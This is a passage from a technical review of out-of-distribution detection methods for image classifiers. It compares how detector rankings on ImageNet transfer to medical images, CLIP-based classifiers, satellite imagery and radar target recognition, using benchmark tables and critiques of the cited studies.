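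The theorems therefore don't imply that a detector will fail on radar images, or do worse on them than on photographs. The positive results don't guarantee success either, because an engineer with only ID images can't check whether the outliers will be separated from the ID data. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. This is consistent with the changing rankings in experiments, but it doesn't explain why a particular detector ranks first on a particular dataset.

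Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap, and because benchmarks resemble average cases more than worst cases. They leave a theory of the average case to future work. Such a theory would have to specify which outliers are likely, which is also the hard part of designing a benchmark.

### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

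The gap between ID inputs and outliers has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and most detectors use the classifier's feature vectors instead of the raw image. A classifier can map very different images to nearly the same feature vector, so ID inputs and outliers that are separate as images can overlap as features. Li and colleagues build on this to argue more broadly that feature-based detectors test whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence-based detectors test whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, neither of which is the same as testing whether the input came from another distribution.

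In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested with dogs as the outliers. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes, but its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it did real trucks.

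Uncertainty about the label can also be high for ordinary ID inputs, such as ImageNet photographs that show several objects. When Li and colleagues used just these photographs as the ID data, logit-based detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features themselves, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID from outlier features and tested it on new examples of both. Even with their largest network, trained on a very large image collection, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. The best ordinary detector did worse, and much of its additional shortfall came from features irrelevant to the outliers being tested. Keeping only the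 most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions that helped with one outlier dataset could hurt with another.

Some common remedies don't address this. One is to measure how much a model's predictions would vary if it had learned slightly different parameters from the same data. As the ID training set grows, the parameters become more certain and this variation shrinks, but outliers don't become less common. Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

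Defenders of these detectors can reply that the practical goal was always to find inputs on which the model is likely to fail, rather than to determine membership. *GradPCA*, for instance, describes the aim as finding such inputs. Flagging an ambiguous ID photograph may then be reasonable, since the classifier might well mislabel it. The reply doesn't help with the dog labelled as a truck, a confident mistake that a detector should flag under either goal.

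A better reply is that the most striking examples come from networks with only two or three classes. A network distinguishing a thousand classes needs many more features, and some of them will probably separate new classes too. Li and colleagues accept that training on more varied data generally improves detection. They show that a classifier doesn't need to learn what distinguishes an outlier, but it may do so anyway. Lee and Kim's radar experiment produced both outcomes, since swapping the known and unknown vehicles made detection much worse.

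## Do rankings from photographs hold in other imaging domains?

The detectors that lead on ImageNet usually did not lead in experiments on medical images, satellite and drone images, drawings and digits. No other detector led in all of these domains.

### Three medical benchmarks

Gutbrod and colleagues built OpenMIBOOD from 14 medical datasets and an extended version of OpenOOD's code. It has three benchmarks, each with its own classifier:

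| Benchmark | What the classifier does | Classes | Near-OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | Tells dividing tumour cells from lookalikes and other tissue | 3 | Other types of tumour, some from dogs |
| Endoscopy | Names the instrument in view during gallbladder surgery | 7, including "no instrument" | Surgery with other instruments |
| Brain scans | Tells Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in MRI scans | 2 | Strokes, brain tumours and CT scans |

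The far-OOD data come from other medical uses, such as heart and abdominal scans for the brain classifier. The team ran 24 post-hoc detectors on all three benchmarks and on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark. The next table shows near-OOD AUROC for nine of the detectors, with each one's rank among the 24 in brackets. NNGuide scales the energy score by how close an input is to the training examples. Residual is the feature-based part of ViM, used without the logits.

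| Detector | ImageNet-1K | Microscopy | Endoscopy | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 81.4% (1) | 55.7% (18) | 39.0% (23) | 84.3% (7) |
| ASH | 79.6% (2) | 56.0% (15) | 40.2% (joint 21) | 76.5% (8) |
| NNGuide | 77.7% (3) | 59.8% (8) | 38.0% (24) | 57.0% (15) |
| ReAct | 77.4% (4) | 57.4% (11) | 48.4% (17) | 70.2% (12) |
| MSP | 76.0% (12) | 55.9% (16) | 50.2% (13) | 53.5% (joint 16) |
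| ViM | 72.1% (19) | 62.7% (4) | 81.1% (2) | 98.4% (2) |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 55.4% (22) | 63.2% (3) | 76.5% (4) | 96.2% (5) |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 54.5% (23) | 91.8% (1) | 97.1% (1) | 99.5% (1) |
| Residual | 48.4% (24) | 65.8% (2) | 77.0% (3) | 96.7% (4) |

SCALE and ASH, the ImageNet leaders, do moderately well on brain scans and poorly on the other two benchmarks. In endoscopy, their AUROCs of about 40% are worse than guessing. The four detectors that lead on medical images rely on distances in feature space, and all rank 19th or lower on ImageNet.

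Across all 24 detectors, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet has a rank correlation of −0.47 with the average over the medical benchmarks. The bottom four detectors in the table and the nearest-neighbour detector account for most of this negative correlation. Without these five, the correlation is about zero, so the ImageNet ranking would have given an engineer almost no guidance in choosing among the other 19.

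Small differences in rank mean little here. The detectors ranked 12th to 19th on microscopy are within 1.4 points of one another, and the ID test sets are small, with 251 cell images, 427 endoscopy frames (all from a single operation) and 181 brain scans. But sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 42 points between SCALE and ViM in endoscopy.

### Why confidence fails on medical images

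The endoscopy classifier shows one way output-based scores can fail. When it labelled ordinary test images as graspers, its confidence averaged 79%. It gave the same label to many robotic instruments from operations on pigs, with an average confidence of 94%. On these robotic images, MSP had an AUROC of 35%, the energy score 14% and ViM 92%.

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors benefit from the uniformity of medical images. The standard deviation of pixel brightness is about 0.15 in the microscopy and endoscopy data, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet. With little variation and few classes, the features of ID images may form tight clusters, which would make an unusual feature vector easy to spot. They offer this explanation as a starting point for research and did not test it. The training recipe may also matter, since it can ruin activation shaping even on ImageNet.

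The winning detector, the many-layer version of Mahalanobis, also had an advantage because the team fitted its layer weights on validation data that included outliers. This can't explain the lead of feature-only detectors as a group, because Residual and the last-layer version of Mahalanobis have no such weights. Without the many-layer version, the five remaining feature-only detectors have an average near-OOD AUROC of 61% on microscopy, 65% on endoscopy and 91% on brain scans, compared with 56%, 49% and 52% for output-based detectors.

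### A new scanner or a new tumour?

The microscopy data make it possible to separate a change of tissue from a change of equipment. Some images show the same type of tumour as the training data but come from other scanners. Two of the other tumour types come from the same institute, scanner and staining procedure as the training data, and the rest do not. Averaging the AUROCs within each group gives:

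| Test images | Mahalanobis, many layers | Residual | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tumour type, new scanner | 99.2% | 60.3% | 53.4% |
| New tumour type, same equipment | 72.6% | 59.7% | 56.9% |
| New tumour type, new equipment | 99.5% | 68.2% | 55.5% |

The many-layer detector scores almost perfectly when images come from a new scanner, but does much worse when only the tumour type is new. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the network's early layers, which respond to simple properties such as edges and colours. Residual's advantage over MSP also shrinks from 13 points to 3 when the equipment stays the same. Much of the feature-based detectors' lead on microscopy therefore seems to come from recognising unfamiliar equipment.

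Whether a detector should flag a known class under new conditions depends on what the detector is for. OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting penalises detectors that do this. For medicine, Gutbrod and colleagues test covariate shifts separately and reward detectors for detecting them. Privacy rules often limit the training data, so a classifier may never see enough scanners to learn to ignore the differences between them. In that case, they argue, a warning about an unfamiliar scanner can be more useful than trying to make the classifier work on it.

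They also doubt that a shift is harmless just because the correct label stays the same. The correct label for a patient with Alzheimer's disease is the same on CT as on MRI, but brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, so a classifier trained on MRI scans can't be expected to work on CT scans. The benchmark counts these CT scans as near-OOD, although they show the same group of people as the training data.

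This choice affects which detector looks best. ViM separates ordinary brain scans from those of a withheld MRI scanner with an AUROC of 97.6%. That is an excellent result if the classifier fails on the withheld scanner's images, but a serious drawback if the classifier works on them. The accuracy figures published with the benchmark cover only ordinary test images, so they don't show which is the case.

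Some covariate shifts are hard to detect with any of these methods. In the endoscopy benchmark, MSP had an AUROC of 24% on frames with moderate smoke, and the many-layer Mahalanobis detector had 46%. The smoke was often away from the instrument, and a classifier trained to identify instruments makes little use of the background. If it had been trained to identify organs, the same smoke might have changed its features much more.

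### One model, seventeen kinds of image

Moving from ImageNet to medicine changed the images, sensor, number of classes and classifier at once. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) kept the network fixed, using CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class name, such as "a photo of a robin", and picks the class whose caption is most similar. Changing the list of names creates a new classifier without any training.

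The team tested seven detectors on 17 in-distribution datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST had their own outliers, while the other 14 shared a sample from OpenOOD's five outlier datasets for ImageNet. The table shows FPR95 for five of the detectors. MCM is MSP computed from the similarities between the image and the class names. NegLabel also compares the image with a long list of other words.

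| ID data | MCM | MaxLogit | Energy score | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61% | 75% | 97% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species | 23% | 2% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite tiles | 98% | 61% | 22% | 0% | 38% |
| Line drawings | 97% | 40% | 16% | 0% | 45% |
| Infographics | 87% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 78% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 32% | 24% | 33% | 0% | 70% |

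Each of the seven detectors had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset. Mahalanobis had the lowest average FPR95, 35%, but classified 96% of outliers as in-distribution when ImageNet-1K was the ID dataset. NegLabel had the lowest worst-case FPR95, 89%.

The shared outliers limit what some rows can show. De la Jara and colleagues did not remove known classes from the pool, so it may contain birds when the ID data are birds. In the satellite row, the outliers are ordinary photographs, so the test is whether a detector can tell a satellite image from a photograph of something else. This is much easier than recognising an unknown type of land, but MCM still failed, while Mahalanobis made almost no mistakes.

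### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals with two properties of the similarities. Level is the highest similarity, so it measures how strongly the image matches its best class. Sharpness is the highest similarity minus the average, so it measures how far the best match stands out. (They also measure sharpness across different parts of the image.) These invented similarities for a classifier with three bird classes show the difference:

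| Image | Robin | Sparrow | Wren | Level | Sharpness | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin (ID) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 34.7% |
| Kettle (outlier) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 34.7% |
| Unknown bird (outlier) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 33.3% |

The kettle's similarities are all 0.14 lower than the robin's. Softmax is unaffected by a difference that is the same for every class, so MCM gives both the same score. MaxLogit is the highest similarity, so it separates them easily. The unknown bird's highest similarity is close to the robin's, but no class stands out, so MCM separates these two better than MaxLogit does.

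The identity log MSP = MaxLogit − energy score shows where the level goes. CLIP's similarities lie so close together that their energy score is almost exactly their average plus log K, where K is the number of classes. Subtracting it from MaxLogit gives

log MCM ≈ highest similarity − average similarity − log K = sharpness − log K

With a fixed list of classes, log K is a constant, so MCM ranks images almost exactly by sharpness. When De la Jara and colleagues replaced MCM with sharpness, FPR95 changed by less than 0.2 points on their main benchmarks. The energy score follows the average similarity, so it measures the overall level but barely depends on whether any one class stands out.

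For bird species, the overall level of the match scores is the useful property for detecting outliers. A photograph of any bird probably matches most bird names fairly well, while most of the outliers match none of them. MaxLogit therefore accepts only 2% of the outliers, whereas MCM, which discards the level, accepts 23%.

Satellite tiles are harder for MCM because the captions CLIP was trained on mostly describe ordinary photographs, and no class name fits a tile especially well. The tiles, which are the ID images here, also lack sharpness. In a larger run with all available images, MCM had an AUROC of 20% on satellite tiles, so it usually scored an ordinary photograph as more in-distribution than a tile. The energy score had an AUROC of 96% on the same images.

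On ImageNet, sharpness works better than level. With 1,000 class names available, many outliers will match at least one fairly well, which raises their level. De la Jara and colleagues tested the effect of the number of names by drawing random subsets of the ImageNet classes while keeping the outliers the same. As they added classes, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM. A longer label list can therefore change how two detectors compare, even with the same camera and network.

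### Why extra words can hurt

NegLabel supplements the class names with thousands of words unlike them, taken from WordNet, a large database of English words. An image gets a high score if it matches the class names much better than the extra words. If "kettle" is not a class name, a photograph of a kettle should match "kettle" or a similar word among the extra words, which lowers its score.

Adding extra words reduced FPR95 on ImageNet-1K from MCM's 61% to 47%, but raised it from 32% to 70% on handwritten digits and from 83% to 89% on CIFAR-100. Extra words help only if outliers match them better than ID images do. CLIP may match a handwritten 7 to "hook" as strongly as to "seven", so the extra words can lower the scores of ID images too. CLIP labels only 38% of the digits correctly, which suggests that the digit names describe these images poorly.

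NegLabel also hardly adapts its word list to the task, as about 90% of the words it chose for other ID datasets were the same as those for ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that the problem is WordNet's coverage, not how the words are chosen. The overlap doesn't establish this, because a better method might have found more suitable words in WordNet. The words also don't always hurt detection outside ImageNet. On satellite tiles, NegLabel accepted 38% of the outliers, while MCM accepted 98%.

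### Requiring every signal to look normal

If level and sharpness fail on different images, a detector could check both. De la Jara and colleagues propose a combined score, the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG), that can be added to an existing detector. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the detector's own score, the level and the sharpness for 1,000 unlabelled ID images.
2. For a new input, convert each of the three numbers into a percentile among those images.
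3. Use the lowest percentile as the final score.

For example, a kettle might be at the 60th percentile for MCM and sharpness but at the 1st percentile for level. Its final score is then 1, and the detector flags it. If the detector averaged the three percentiles instead, the score would be about 40, and it might not flag the kettle.

The team measured the gain on two ImageNet benchmarks, two CIFAR benchmarks and handwritten digits, giving the three groups equal weight. CEG lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% and improved all nine detectors they tried by 9 to 36 points. It also made the choice of detector matter less. Among five detectors that use only the class names and the image, the gap between the best and worst fell from 30 points to 3.

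A control experiment supports the explanation in terms of level and sharpness. Adding level alone to MCM lowered FPR95 to 32.0%, and adding sharpness alone lowered it to 37.5%. This order is expected because MCM already contains most of the sharpness information. Replacing both with random noise raised FPR95 to 54.1%, so taking a minimum does not help by itself.

These gains may be larger than a new user would see, because the team designed CEG on smaller versions of the same five benchmarks. They then applied it, with all settings fixed, to two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. MCM's average FPR95 fell by 14 and 9 points, but it rose in five of the ten tests. Adding CEG also can't fully make up for a poor choice of score. On satellite tiles, it reduced MCM's FPR95 from 99.6% to 65.0%, while the energy score alone gave 16.8%. Adding CEG to the energy score worsened its FPR95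 to 24.1%.

### The same images, another model

De la Jara and colleagues also compared CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core on the same images and class names. They tested five detectors on 13 groups of ID data, one of which averaged the results for six image styles, such as paintings and drawings. The best detector changed with the model in 7 of the 13 groups. On CIFAR-10, for instance, MaxLogit was best with CLIP and SigLIP2, and MCM was best with PE-Core.

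In the other six groups, the same detector came first with all three models. This was the energy score on satellite tiles and MaxLogit on birds, food, pets, digits and CIFAR-100. The ID data therefore predicted the best detector fairly well in some cases, but the size of the differences could still vary a lot. On handwritten digits, MCM had an FPR95 of 32% with CLIP, 89% with SigLIP2 and 38% with PE-Core.

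### Satellites, drones and infrared cameras

In the CLIP experiments, the outliers for the satellite tiles were ordinary photographs. In *OpenEarthSensing*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark whose outliers are also images of the Earth. It contains 157,674 images in 189 classes, such as churches and palaces. The images come from five sources: two collections of colour satellite images and one each of colour drone images, multispectral images and infrared images.

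The team trained a ResNet-50 on 94 classes from the first satellite collection. The other 95 classes served as near-OOD data, split into an easy and a hard group by how much they differed from the known classes. Scene photographs from SUN served as far-OOD data. MSP and MaxLogit did relatively well in nearly all settings, and MSP beat most methods that require special training. The tests also included SCALE, ASH, ReAct, ViM and Mahalanobis, and neither the methods that lead on ImageNet nor those that lead on medical images had a clear advantage.

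The team then kept the classifier and changed the source of the test images. In the infrared test, for example, a detector had to accept infrared images of the known classes and flag infrared images of unknown ones. Recognizing the new sensor therefore doesn't help the detector, whereas in the medical benchmarks flagging images from a new scanner counts as correct.

Average performance fell by about 20–30% when the new images differed in angle, height, resolution or time, and by about 30–40% when the type of sensor changed. Xiang and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. They attribute the fall to detectors mistaking known classes for outliers under new conditions. The far-OOD test may make this worse, because SUN's colour photographs could look more like the colour training images than infrared images of known classes do.

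Vision-language models also needed tuning on the benchmark's images. Without it, MCM did poorly, even with a version of CLIP trained on satellite and aerial images. Adding extra words helped somewhat, but less than tuning the image encoder.

### What changed in each comparison

These studies can all show that a ranking failed to transfer, but some can identify the cause better than others. "Scene" here means what the images show.

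| Comparison | Scene | Sensor | Label set | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to medical images | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | Feature-based detectors replaced activation shaping at the top |
| One ID dataset to another, with CLIP | Changed | Changed in some cases | Changed | Same | The best detector changed repeatedly |
| Fewer to more ImageNet classes, with CLIP | More classes | Same | Changed | Same | MaxLogit fell further behind MCM |
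| CLIP to SigLIP2 or PE-Core | Same | Same | Same | Changed | The best detector changed in 7 of 13 groups |
| Colour satellite to infrared images | Other images, shared classes | Changed | Fewer classes tested | Same | Performance fell, but MSP and MaxLogit stayed relatively strong |

The evidence is clearest for the effect of the model, because De la Jara and colleagues changed only the model. Their experiment with subsets of ImageNet isolates the effect of the label set nearly as well. The effect of the sensor is less certain. The infrared test comes closest to isolating it, but its images show different places and cover only 36 of the 94 known classes. A cleaner experiment would be to photograph the same objects with two sensors, train a classifier on each set of images in the same way, and compare the detector rankings.

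## What can be concluded from tests on radar and other target-recognition sensors?

Detectors developed on photographs sometimes work on radar images and sometimes do worse than guessing. Radar tests give little direct evidence about whether detectors rank the same on radar images as on photographs, because the tests rarely run the same detectors on both. The main radar datasets also have a weakness, which is that the ground around a vehicle often reveals its type.

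### How radar images differ from photographs

The MSTAR images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes into an image. Each pixel combines echoes from many small reflectors. These echoes reinforce or cancel one another almost at random, so even a uniform field looks grainy, an effect called speckle. Most SAR datasets record only the strength of the echo, so an image has one channel instead of the three in a color photograph.

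A vehicle's appearance also depends heavily on the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) suggests that this is because the angle changes the length of the shadow, which parts reflect most strongly, and the distortion that shifts tall parts towards the radar.

These differences make some of the detectors' assumptions less likely to hold. Mahalanobis treats each class as a single cloud of feature vectors around an average, but front and side views of the same tank may not form a single cloud. A network pretrained on colour photographs takes three channels of input, so the same grey image has to be copied into each. Lee and Kim add that speckle and background clutter make different targets look alike, and that researchers have rarely tried feature-based detectors on SAR.

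Few public datasets exist. MSTAR dates from the late 1990s, and all its vehicles stood in one grass field. The 2020 survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* points out that everyone has the MSTAR test images, so researchers can tune their methods to those images.

### What stands in for an unknown target

Radar researchers have used several kinds of outlier, and each represents different future inputs:

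| Outliers in the test | Future inputs they could represent |
|---|---|
| Vehicle types withheld from MSTAR | A new vehicle at a familiar site, seen by the same radar |
| Simulated vehicles | New vehicles, if the detector doesn't simply react to the simulation |
| Known vehicles from a new angle | Familiar vehicles under new conditions |
| Ships, with open sea as the ID data | Any target in a scene that should be empty |
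| Targets from another radar collection | A new site, a new radar and new targets all at once |
| Noise, digits or photographs | A broken sensor or a misrouted file |

### Withholding vehicles from MSTAR

Lee and Kim withheld five groups of MSTAR vehicles in turn. Each time, they trained a small convolutional network on a quarter of the training images of the remaining types. The table shows AUROC for five detectors. The correlation method scores an input by how closely its feature vector correlates with those of training images. The ViM column gives the better of two versions.

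| Vehicles withheld | Mahalanobis | Nearest-neighbour | ViM | OpenMax | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D7, T62, T72, ZIL131, ZSU23 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 74.9% | 74.2% | 80.7% |
| 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70 | 44.9% | 63.1% | 52.3% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| BMP2, BTR70, D7, ZIL131, ZSU23 | 71.6% | 84.0% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 82.8% |
| 2S1, BMP2, BTR70 | 46.3% | 91.1% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 86.8% |
| All except 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2 | 91.8% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

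The Mahalanobis detector came first on the first split and last on the second, which swapped the known and unknown vehicles. A radar team that tried only the first split would probably have chosen this detector. However, the nearest-neighbour detector came first or second on every split, so the ranking is not arbitrary.

The amount of training data also affected which detector did better. On the first split, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 94.6% and Mahalanobis 92.9% with all 1,784 training images, but with only 90 images they scored 59.6% and 79.9%. On photographs, Tajwar and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis lost most of its wins over ODIN when they cut the training data. The two studies used different networks and rival detectors, but a rule such as "avoid Mahalanobis when data are scarce" evidently doesn't hold everywhere.

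A good AUROC did not guarantee a usable threshold. Lee and Kim set each class's threshold at the most extreme score among its training images. With all the training data, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 99% of known vehicles but flagged only 9% of unknown ones, despite an AUROC of 92.9%. With a tenth of the data, it flagged every unknown vehicle but accepted only 2% of known ones, probably because a covariance matrix estimated from few images fits them so closely that every new image looks distant. Setting the threshold on held-out images would avoid this error.

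### Simulated vehicles and noise

*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* tested a wider range of outliers. A network first learned general features from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them showing ships. A small classifier then learned to recognise seven MSTAR types from a few labelled images of each. The detector was MSP with a temperature of 100.

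The table shows AUROC with 25 labelled images per type, averaged over 250 runs. In the second column, the classifier was also trained with Outlier Exposure, using the images from the first stage as outliers.

| Outliers | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three withheld MSTAR types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles, roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Simulated vehicles, "medium" background | 61.2% | 93.6% |
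| Simulated vehicles, grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |

With ordinary training, the withheld vehicles were the easiest outliers and the noise and digits were the hardest. Outlier Exposure reversed this, adding 2.3 points on withheld vehicles and between 29 and 78 points on everything else. A benchmark of noise and digits would therefore have ranked the two classifiers correctly but greatly exaggerated how much Outlier Exposure helps to detect an unknown vehicle at the same site. The gains may differ because Outlier Exposure mainly taught the classifier to recognise images from other sources, since nearly all its training outliers came from other radars.

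The three simulated sets also suggest that the background affects the score. They were built to match MSTAR's recording conditions but with different backgrounds, and the grass set, whose background is closest to MSTAR's field, was the hardest to detect in both columns.

### A new angle looks like a new vehicle

The same paper compared withheld vehicles with known vehicles seen from 30° instead of 15°. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, so a threshold that flagged the withheld vehicles would also flag most of the known vehicles at 30°.

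Rainey and colleagues, whose nearest-neighbour detector flagged most of the high-angle images, also checked whether its flags predicted labelling errors. On ordinary measured images, the four networks correctly labelled 76% to 92% of the images the detector accepted and 52% to 78% of those it flagged. Flags were therefore associated with errors, but most flagged images were still labelled correctly. On the high-angle images, the network with the most flags (96%) was also the most accurate (81%). Across all 50 trained networks, the share of high-angle images accepted had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). The high-angle test had only 114 images of two vehicles, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship.

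### Ships against open sea

Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, used no vehicle classes. Their ID data were patches of open sea from HRSID, a public collection of radar images, and their outliers were patches containing a ship or its wake. The detector used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, trained only on photographs. GEPC rotates, flips or slightly shifts an image and measures whether the model's response changes in the same way. Rouzoumka and colleagues expect this match to be closer on familiar images than on outliers.

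AUROC was 85.3% for ships from HRSID and 100% for ships from SSDD, another collection. The first figure is doubtful because the same row of results gives an FPR95 of zero, which would require an AUROC of at least 95% under either convention. If the 85.3% is right, the detector did better when the ships came from another collection than when the outliers differed only in containing a ship. The test included no empty sea from SSDD, so it cannot show whether the detector responded to the ships in SSDD or to other features of that collection.

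This design suits a patrol aircraft searching empty water. It gives no information about detecting an unknown type of ship among known ones.

### How much of the score comes from the vehicle?

Researchers have known since 2004 that the ground in MSTAR images helps to identify the vehicles. Shaya measured the effect with a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, and repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection that covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes at four depression angles. The public release that Shaya used has about 97,000 images.

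Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything outside such a square blacked out. The test images had the same treatment as the training images. Each figure is the average accuracy of three training runs:

| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
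| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the background-only network was given only a frame 16 pixels wide and identified the missing vehicle almost three times in four. A smaller mask gave nearly the same accuracy (74.9%), so the information isn't concentrated right beside the vehicle, where a shadow would fall. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR were not always in the centre, so their position could also have been a clue, but a network given only the mask's position reached just 5.2% accuracy.

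The middle column may overstate the effect for a new recording, even in a familiar scene. The official split divides the images at random, and Shaya notes elsewhere that images of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. The same patch of ground can therefore appear in both training and test images.

These results show that the background contains enough information to identify many vehicles, but not that an ordinary network uses it. Tests in new scenes give better evidence that it does. A network trained on whole images from two simple scenes was 96.8% accurate on other images from those scenes and 22.8% accurate in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar background had been misleading the network.

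However, removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The vehicle-only network's score also fell, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Its square still included some nearby ground, and the vehicles themselves may look different in a cluttered scene, so the background is probably only part of the problem.

Pretraining on radar images did not help. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, scored 79.2% on MSTAR backgrounds alone, while ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on photographs, scored 73.3%. On whole images from the new scenes, SARATR-X's accuracy was only 16.8%.

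### Could a detector recognise the site?

Shaya tested classifiers and no outlier detectors, so what follows for detectors is an inference. If a classifier's features describe the ground as well as the vehicle, a detector that uses those features may flag an image because the ground is unfamiliar. In the extreme case, a detector would ignore the vehicle and give one score to every image from the training site and a lower score to every other image. Its AUROC would depend entirely on how the researchers combined vehicles and sites:

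| Should be accepted | Should be flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Known vehicles, training site | Unknown vehicles, new site | 100% |
| Known vehicles, training site | Unknown vehicles, training site | 50% |
| Known vehicles, new site | Unknown vehicles, training site | 0% |

A test that takes its outliers from another radar collection is set up like the first row, so it could give this useless detector a perfect score.

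Withholding MSTAR vehicles should produce the case in the second row, since the known and unknown vehicles share a field and a radar. But the background-only result makes this less certain. If each vehicle type has recognisable ground around it, a withheld type comes with unfamiliar ground, and a detector could flag the ground rather than the vehicle. According to the 2020 survey, the SAMPLE images that Rainey and colleagues used may share MSTAR's background constraints, and so may have a similar problem.

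None of these radar studies tested the explanation directly, for example by giving a detector images with the vehicle removed. The results for simulated vehicles on grass and for SSDD ships both fit it, but neither experiment isolates the background. Lee and Kim's work gives mixed evidence. They subtracted the feature vectors of training images from that of the input, partly to try to cancel clutter common to both. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 46.3% to 87.1% when the 2S1, BMP2 and BTR70 were withheld, but it made the nearest-neighbour detector worse on all five splits.

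Detecting an unfamiliar site can be useful. In the new ATRNet-STAR scenes, the classifier mislabelled 77% of the known vehicles, so a detector that flagged every image would have stopped far more wrong answers than right ones. But it is a mistake to report this result as an ability to recognise unknown vehicles, because the detector would still miss an unknown vehicle at a familiar site.

Another of Shaya's experiments shows how the recording angle can mislead a classifier. The network was trained on all 40 vehicle types at 15°, but on only 30 of them at 60°. Tested on the other ten at 60°, it labelled 9.0% of images correctly, compared with 22.4% when the training data included no 60° images. It labelled 90% of the test images as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at 60°. Shaya describes these errors as confident, but the published results include only label counts, not confidence,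 so we can't tell from them whether MSP or another detector would have flagged the images.

### Faces, cars and other sensors

Short-range radar provides a test with more detectors. Kahya, Sivrikaya and colleagues (2025), in *FARE*, recorded faces from 25 cm with a 60 GHz radar. Five people were known to the classifier and eleven others served as outliers. A ResNet-34 identified the known people with 99.15% accuracy, and the team ran ten existing detectors with it. They reported a separate AUROC for each known person. The averages and ranges for eight of the detectors, and for the team's own method, are:

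| Detector | Average AUROC | Range over five people |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 95.8% | 90.9–98.0% |
| KL matching | 77.9% | 67.9–91.2% |
| MaxLogit | 53.4% | 51.1–56.6% |
| ODIN | 53.2% | 48.5–59.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 52.8% | 42.6–64.4% |
| Energy score | 46.5% | 29.4–67.2% |
| ReAct | 41.3% | 25.1–56.0% |
| MSP | 33.8% | 26.1–45.2% |
| GradNorm | 5.6% | 0.0–15.9% |

KL matching compares the classifier's probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. FARE trains small networks to reconstruct the classifier's features at several depths and flags inputs they reconstruct badly.

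Most detectors performed close to chance or worse, even though the classifier was almost perfect on the people it knew. GradNorm's result is the strangest, because reversing its score would give an average AUROC of 94.4%, almost as good as FARE's. Either strangers' faces reverse the pattern GradNorm relies on, or the software used the wrong sign. The outliers also came from only eleven people, however many radar frames each one supplied.

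*Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) created outliers by removing receiver channels and adding noise. AUROC was 97.4% to 99.1% for the EDL method and 94.1% to 95.9% for the ENS method. These outliers represent a failing antenna, so the figures don't measure how well either method detects an unfamiliar object on the road.

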